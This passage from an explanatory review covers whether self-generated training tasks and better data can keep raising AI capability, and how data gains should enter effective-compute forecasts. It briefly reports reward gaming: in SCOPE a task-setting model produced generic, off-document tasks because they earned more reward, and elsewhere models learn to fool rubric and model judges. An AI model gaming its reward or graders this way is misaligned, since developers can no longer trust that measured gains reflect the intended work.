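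The gains may come largely from ability the models already had. Zhao and colleagues also trained a general 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose score rose from 39.8 to about 47. The standard version, which its developers had trained to follow instructions, already scored 46.7. Self-set tasks replaced a lot of human data here but did not take the model much beyond what its developers had achieved by ordinary methods.

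Later work casts doubt on how long such gains last. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied R-Zero, a related method in which a model writes maths questions and treats its own most common answer as correct. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 15 rounds. Its accuracy peaked in round 4 and began to decline in round 9.

To find out why, they trained a small model on each round's questions and answers and measured how well it predicted the next round's. They define the new information in round t as

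C_t = average loss on round t − average loss on round t − 1,

where the small model has learned from round t − 1. If the new text is no harder to predict than the old, C_t is zero and the round has added nothing new. In the R-Zero run, it reached zero in round 3, just before accuracy peaked. Wang and colleagues report the same rise, plateau and decline in five more methods. They recommend stopping once the measure stays low, or continuing with data from outside the loop.

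Other papers give more specific reasons for the decline. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) explains that the questions drift towards being trivial or unsolvable. *R-Diverse* (2026) finds that questions can look new while repeating the same underlying skills. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which collapse usually followed if the system did not control which tasks entered training or did not tie the rewards to something real.

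In R-Zero, a mistake that the model makes often enough becomes the answer it trains on. Absolute Zero avoids this by running programs to check answers, but even an exact check can't make the model invent a new kind of problem. Although programs can in theory express an endless variety of problems, a model that learns from its own questions may keep returning to the few kinds it knows.

According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), several successors have brought back outside material. One writes questions from documents, another uses human-labelled examples, and a third gives the model tools. *SCOPE* (2026) extends self-set tasks to open-ended writing. A fixed copy of the original model writes rubrics from documents and grades the answers. Without extra checks, the task-setting model produced generic tasks unrelated to the document, because those earned more reward. These changes suggest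 that models can write most of the tasks but need a supply of outside material.

### Whether better models can keep the supply growing

Improving a model both adds to and reduces the supply of useful training environments. A better model builds more reliable environments, catches more faulty graders and can learn from tasks that used to be too hard. But more of the existing tasks also become too easy for it. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that a developer might drop a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. If a model's skill at building tasks grows at least as fast as its skill at solving them, new tasks can replace the ones that become too easy.

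DeepSeek's results make this plausible for work such as trip planning and coding, where checking is much easier than solving. But they come from only a few rounds, and the company has not published a comparison of the gains from each round. The declining runs with self-set tasks are a warning, but they used small models and little or no outside material. A large developer is in a considerably better position because it can keep adding new software, documents and records of real use.

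Human work may therefore limit the supply less than the price of a hand-made task suggests. When experts write every task by hand, the supply grows only as fast as the payroll. But if an expert spends the afternoon it takes to write one task describing a realistic situation instead, and a model builds 50 sound tasks from it, the expert's cost per task falls fiftyfold. The number of different situations experts can describe still limits the supply, because training on 50 versions of one tax problem won't teach a model to plan a factory.

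The prospects are worse in subjects where answers can't be checked quickly. Brown suggests working backwards from known answers. For example, one model writes a question from a document, and another has to answer it without being told which document to use. That works for finding facts, but it doesn't help much with judging a business strategy whose results take years to appear. Rubrics and model judges can stand in for the missing result, but models can learn to fool them. Simulators have a similar problem, because a simulated market rewards whatever works in the simulation, whether or not it would work in a real market. A developer can reset a copied website and try again within seconds, but a clinical trial takes years, and nobody can run it 16 times to find the best attempt.

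## Putting data gains into effective-compute forecasts

Forecasters usually predict effective compute by multiplying two growth rates, one for training compute and one for software. Software here means anything that lets a developer reach the same ability with less compute, so the second rate includes gains from filtering, rewriting, expert work and new environments. If some of those gains run out, a forecast that extends the old rate will be too high. The size of the error depends on how much of past software progress came from data and how data gains grow from here.

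### Published rates of software progress

An Epoch AI review collects estimates of how fast the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls. Ho and colleagues (2024) and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) both estimate a 3-fold fall each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates 6-fold, and Aaron Scher (2025) about 20-fold. Anson Ho, who wrote the review, gives 10-fold as his best guess once post-training is included.

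| Estimate | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3 | 1.5 to 64 (95% interval) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3 | 2 to 40 (95% interval) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 1 to 50, depending on the models used |
| Ho's best guess | 10 | 2 to 50 (80% interval) |
| Scher | 20 | 2 to 200 (80% interval) |

The 6-fold estimate shows how data gets into these rates. Its researchers combined scores from many benchmarks into one capability number for each model, and assumed that

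capability = k × ln(training compute) + b.

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b covers everything else. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three of Meta's Llama families, because models in a family share algorithms and data. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

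Better data and better algorithms both raise b, and the calculation does not separate their effects. The result is also very sensitive to k. One Llama family gives a k of 0.20 and a yearly factor of 4, while another gives a k of 0.12 and a yearly factor of 20, and each family has only four models.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists the same problem among the limits of compute efficiency as a measure of progress, since the measure doesn't separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data or larger training runs. It adds that compute efficiency doesn't measure the best performance anyone can reach. The compute needed to score 50% on a benchmark could fall every year while the best score stays at 75%.

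Controlled experiments have found much smaller gains than these rates imply. Ho points out that at 10-fold a year, the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would bring a million-fold gain, although the two models have fairly similar designs. Even 3-fold a year would compound to 729-fold over that period. The small experiment with corpora and model recipes from 2019 to 2025 found a combined gain of about 15-fold. The difference could come from post-training, kinds of data the experiment left out, gains that appear only in large models, or errors in the published rates.

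### Gains that grow with compute

Ho and colleagues' estimate of 3-fold a year amounts to a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to find where this gain came from by removing improvements from a small Transformer, one at a time and then together, and measuring how much more compute the model needed. All the improvements they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM design, together cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so algorithmic improvements overlap, much as data and recipes do.

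To explain the remaining gap, they treat the multiplier as a function of compute. If the old method uses compute C, the new method matches it with C/f(C). They estimate that at 2023 training budgets, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers contributed a factor of 352, a correction to the balance between model size and training data contributed a further factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted contributed 2.6. Multiplied together, these give about 3,360, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two factors account for 88% of the total on a log scale, where a factor of 4 counts twice as much as a factor of 2.

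These figures are extrapolated a long way, from experiments whose largest models had 29 million parameters. They also leave a factor of 6.5 unexplained, some of which might come from better data. Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments with datasets, and they left data out of their total because the literature gave only an uncertain estimate of a factor of up to 3. Even if data explained the whole factor of 6.5, it would account for less than a fifth of the 22,000-fold gain on a log scale. In the experiment with corpora from 2019 to 2025, data made up about two thirds of the separate gains. Much of this difference is probably due to the periods covered, because the earlier one includes the invention of the Transformer and ends before the best filtered corpora appeared.

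A rate that depends on compute can also mislead forecasters. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who keeps training the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer with ever more compute. Its efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays constant at twofold. They assume compute grows 4.1-fold a year. If it grew only 2-fold, the apparent 63% would fall to roughly 27%, even though research had not slowed down.

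### Where forecasting models put data

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates when AI systems will automate coding and then the rest of AI research. It has one term for software efficiency and none for data. The project acknowledges that it implicitly assumes progress in data to be proportional to progress in algorithms. If A is the multiplier from algorithms and G the multiplier from data, then

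ln G = c × ln A

for some constant c. Data can't run out in this model while algorithms keep improving.

Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, thinks modelling data separately would lengthen his timelines a bit, at least if developers can't fully rely on synthetic data. In December 2025 he moved his median date from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors in the model and possible data bottlenecks. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) changed much of the model but kept this assumption about data, and Lifland repeated his warning.

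*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model, also reduces all algorithmic progress to effective compute, but suggests that future versions could include data as a complementary input alongside compute. That would be a bigger change than adding a multiplier. A multiplier implies that a developer can always make up for worse data by spending more on compute, whereas if the two inputs are complementary, extra compute helps less when data is scarce and past some point may hardly help at all.

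Some models include diminishing returns but no ceiling. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) predicts the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. It uses one software multiplier, written here as S, which grows according to

dS/dt ∝ S^(1 − β) × X^λ,

where X is the compute spent on experiments, and β and λ are positive. Each further percentage gain takes more experimental compute than the last. But if X keeps growing at a steady rate g_X, S can keep growing at a rate of λg_X/β indefinitely. Ideas get harder to find in this model but never run out, whereas a source with a ceiling stops producing gains however fast X grows.

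*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts a share s of the growth in task length as software progress, which again includes data. Forethought comes closest to treating data separately, with its human-quality ceiling. But it expects progress to continue above that level, with about the same extra difficulty at each step. In a forecast, this would lower the growth rate of G without capping it.

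### Four shapes for the data multiplier

A forecaster who wants a separate term for data could use one of these formulas, where G is the data multiplier and t is the number of years since the starting date.

| Shape | Formula | What it could describe |
|---|---|---|
| Constant growth | ln G = g·t | A source that renews itself |
| Ceiling | ln G = ln K · (1 − e^(−kt)) | Filtering a fixed archive |
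| Succession of sources | ln G = Σ ln K_i · (1 − e^(−k_i(t − t_i))) | Filtering, then rewriting, then new environments |
| Falling with compute | G = (C*/C)^γ until C reaches C*, then 1 | A strict filter compared with the whole archive |

In the ceiling formula, K is the largest multiplier the source can provide, and k determines how fast developers approach it. The succession formula sums several such curves, each starting at its own date t_i. In the last formula, C is training compute and C* is the amount of compute at which the filter stops helping, near 10^30 FLOPs according to one extrapolation. Effective compute is then proportional to C^(1 − γ). With a negative γ and no end point at C*, the formula would describe a method that works better in larger runs.

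A succession of sources can look almost exactly like constant growth. Suppose developers find a new source every two years, each with a K of 2.28 and a k of 0.5. Eventually, G grows by a factor of 1.67 one year and 1.36 the next, which averages 1.51. Growth looks smooth if new sources arrive before developers have used up much of the old ones, that is, if k times the years between arrivals is well below 1.

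The two shapes diverge only when the next new source isn't found. In this example, if discoveries stop just before the next one is due, the sources already in use can raise G by only another factor of 1.6, however long developers keep working on them. With constant growth, G would rise by that factor in about 14 months.

To keep the average at 1.51, each new source must also provide its full factor of 2.28 on top of the earlier ones, which gets difficult if sources overlap. For example, rewriting improved loss far less when the original corpus was DCLM than when it was FineWeb-Edu.

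### A worked forecast

The small experiment found that web corpora improved by a factor of 1.51 per year between 2019 and 2025, for a total gain of 12. As an illustration, if data keeps improving at this rate, it will add a further factor of 1.51^5, or 7.9, over the next five years.

Suppose filtering can yield at most a 20-fold gain. This figure is invented, because nobody has measured the ceiling. Developers have already achieved a 12-fold gain, so only a factor of 20/12, or about 1.7, remains. The forecast based on constant growth is then too high by a factor of 7.9/1.7, or about 4.7. That equals roughly one year of growth in training compute at 5-fold a year, or 1.1 years at the 4.1-fold rate that Gundlach and colleagues use.

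The error is much larger if software progresses 10-fold a year and half of that, on a log scale, comes from data. Data then contributes a factor of about 3.2 (√10) a year, or 316 over five years. If data can contribute only a further factor of 1.7 in total, the five-year forecast is too high by a factor of about 190.

| | Web corpora only | Half of 10-fold software progress |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly factor from data | 1.51 | 3.16 |
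| Five more years at that rate | 7.9 | 316 |
| What remains under the ceiling | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Overestimate after five years | 4.7 | 190 |
| The same in years of 5-fold compute growth | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Delay in reaching the forecast level | 0.9 years | 1.9 years |

The delay in the last row is shorter because algorithms keep improving while developers catch up. In the second column, effective compute still grows 15.8-fold a year (5 × 3.16) after data gains end, and it reaches the year-5 forecast shortly before the end of year 7. In the first column, algorithms improve 1.24-fold a year, the rate from the same small experiment.

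The second column is close to a worst case. If data's contribution grew by a factor of √10 a year, it would already have reached 1,000 in six years. Keeping 1.7 as the remainder therefore assumes that the ceiling is about 1,700 and that developers have almost reached it. A factor of 1,000 would have to include much more than filtering, such as rewriting, expert work and environments, and several of those sources were still producing gains in 2026. If new sources kept data's contribution growing at half its former logarithmic rate, they would add a factor of about 18 in five years. The overestimate would then fall from a factor of 190 to about 11, which is equivalent to 1.5 years of compute growth.

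Even in the worst case, progress would slow but not stop. The AI Futures Project assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* put the index's growth at 15 points a year. If that corresponds to 50-fold growth in effective compute (5-fold from compute and 10-fold from software), losing data gains would cut the index's growth to about 11 points a year over the five years.

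A calculation from the capability scores gives a similar result. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the best models' scores rose by about 0.55 units a year, and software improvements alone would have raised them by about 0.3 units a year with compute held fixed. If half of that 0.3 came from better data, losing the data gains would slow progress by a little more than a quarter.

If the multiplier from better data shrinks as compute grows, forecasts could overestimate effective compute by more than if the multiplier only stopped rising. For example, if the advantage of filtering fell from 8x to 1x as training runs grew, even a forecast that assumed no further gains from data would be too high by a factor of 8, or 1.3 years of compute growth. Other data gains would probably offset some of this loss.

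### Why past growth doesn't reveal the ceiling

It might seem that a forecaster could estimate K by fitting the ceiling formula to past gains. This doesn't work while growth is steady. When kt is small, the formula is approximately

ln G ≈ (k × ln K) × t,

so the early data reveal only the product of k and ln K. A low ceiling that developers approach quickly gives the same early growth as a high ceiling that they approach slowly.

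The table shows four curves that all start at 1 in 2019 and reach 12 in 2025.

| Ceiling K | G in 2022 | G in 2025 | Further gain by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.8 | 12 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 12 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 12 | 3.9 |
| None (constant growth) | 3.5 | 12 | 7.9 |

Researchers would have to tell 4.0 from 3.5 in the middle of the series to distinguish a ceiling of 1,000 from no ceiling. The experiment with yearly corpora isn't nearly precise enough, because one corpus did worse than the one before it and the choice of corpus for each year was partly arbitrary. A ceiling of 20 would be easier to detect, since growth would already have slowed a lot, but a temporary slowdown between two sources would look the same.

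Better evidence has to come from experiments designed to provide it. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a 2025 essay by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, argues that existing estimates rely on weak measures of both research effort and its results. It proposes tests that isolate the contribution of data and that give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets. The most useful test for finding the ceiling on data gains would apply one method repeatedly to the same material. The Ultra-FineWeb team did this when it retrained its filter, and it found no gain after the first round.

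### Counting the same gain twice

Making better data often takes compute, and some forecasts count that compute twice. Suppose a model needs 10 units of compute on an old corpus and 4 on a rewritten one, and the rewriting takes 2. The multiplier should be

G = C_old / (C_training + C_data) = 10 / (4 + 2) = 1.7,

instead of 10/4, or 2.5. A developer who uses the same rewrites in five training runs can divide their cost by five, which raises G to 2.3. The mistake is to include the 2 units in the developer's growing compute and then multiply the total by 2.5.

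Teacher models cause a larger version of this problem, because the usual accounting omits the teacher's compute, as in the DistilBERT example. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models for this reason. But developers rarely disclose how much of a model's training text came from other models, so the published rates of progress probably still include some gains that came from teachers' compute. Ho doubts that this explains all of the measured progress, because studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress.

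Forecasts can also overstate progress by ignoring what developers spend on data. If a developer moves a tenth of its compute budget to expert tasks and gets a multiplier of 1.2 from them, its effective compute rises by only 8%, because 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. A forecast that derives compute from the whole budget and then applies the 1.2 multiplier would put the gain at 20%. If data keeps improving only because developers double their spending on it every year, the improvement will slow when budgets stop growing, just as compute growth would. A model that ties software progress to the number of researchers and experiments would miss that slowdown.

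*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a related error in counting gains from keeping chips busy. Suppose a growing cluster drops from 60% to 40% of its theoretical speed, and engineers bring it back to 60%. A forecaster who has already counted the new chips at 60% would count this work twice by adding a 1.5-fold gain. Steven Byrnes suspects that this kind of double counting inflates Dario Amodei's estimate that efficiency improves about 4-fold a year.

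The same applies to data. If a larger training run lowers the compute multiplier of a filtered corpus from 8 to 6, and new text restores it to 8, effective compute has grown only as fast as physical compute.

### Faster research on a finite stock

AI systems that do research could speed up data work considerably, because much of it is trial and error of the kind Ryan Greenblatt thinks they could do. But searching a fixed archive faster doesn't add anything to it. In the ceiling formula, a speed-up raises the rate k but not the ceiling K. With a ceiling of 20 and a factor of 12 already used, developers at their normal pace would gain a factor of 1.5 in five years. Automated researchers working ten times as fast would get the same gain in six months, with almost nothing left to find afterward.

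Automation therefore makes the choice of formula much more important. Here are the gains from one year of data work, using the same figures as before.

| Speed of research | Constant growth | Ceiling of 20 | Ratio between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.51 | 1.14 | 1.3 |
| Ten times faster | 62 | 1.62 | 38 |

A forecaster who chooses the wrong formula makes a small error in the first year if research moves at its normal speed, but a very large one if research is ten times faster.

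Automated researchers could have a more lasting effect by finding new sources sooner, which would add further terms to the succession formula, but this may require different skills. The AI Futures Project separates coding from what it calls research taste, the ability to choose directions, select experiments and learn from them. Testing a thousand versions of a filter mostly takes coding. Guessing that rewritten pages or copied websites would make good training data takes more taste, so automation might first speed up the part of data work with the least potential for gains.

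Experiments also need compute, which automated researchers don't create. Ho and Whitfill estimate the returns to software research by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in research inputs. They put the yearly logarithmic growth rates at about 1.1 for software (equal to a factor of 3), 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for labour, and they give compute about two thirds of the weight. The return on both inputs together is

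1.1 / (2/3 × 1.3 + 1/3 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

If AI systems multiply the labour but not the compute, this return falls to 0.32, about a third of its value. Ten times as much cumulative research labour would then make software about 2.1 times as efficient (10^0.32). The return would have to be above 1 for software progress to keep accelerating without more compute.

If software improves 10-fold a year, the same calculation gives a return on labour of about 0.67. But if half of that progress came from data sources that are nearly used up, the future return falls back to about 0.33. Forecasters who use the fast historical rate to argue for an explosion in AI progress therefore need to show that the data gains included in that rate can continue.

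Experiments that use little compute could ease the compute shortage, and data work has many of them, such as the quick tests behind Ultra-FineWeb. But the dataset that does best in a small test may not be the best at larger scale, as sometimes happened in comparisons of treated web text. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Thousands of automated researchers could produce a long list of promising corpora, but a developer would still have to test the best few in expensive, large-scale runs.

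A better corpus also helps only after someone trains a model on it. The AI Futures Project added this delay to its model in August 2026, and progress after automation became somewhat slower in its simulations. The delay probably matters most for pretraining text, because using a new corpus fully means repeating the longest stage of training. A developer can train an existing model on new reinforcement learning tasks much sooner.

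Progress could also be capped by how well millions of virtual researchers can divide their work and recombine the results, according to a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell summarized in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Data experiments should suffer less from this limit than most research, since a thousand filters can be tested separately. Combining the ones that help is harder, because two of them may fix the same problem.

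Automated researchers can also enlarge the stock of data by making more themselves, as DeepSeek's model does when it builds environments. But the gains would match constant growth only if each new batch improved the newer model as much as the previous batch improved the older one.
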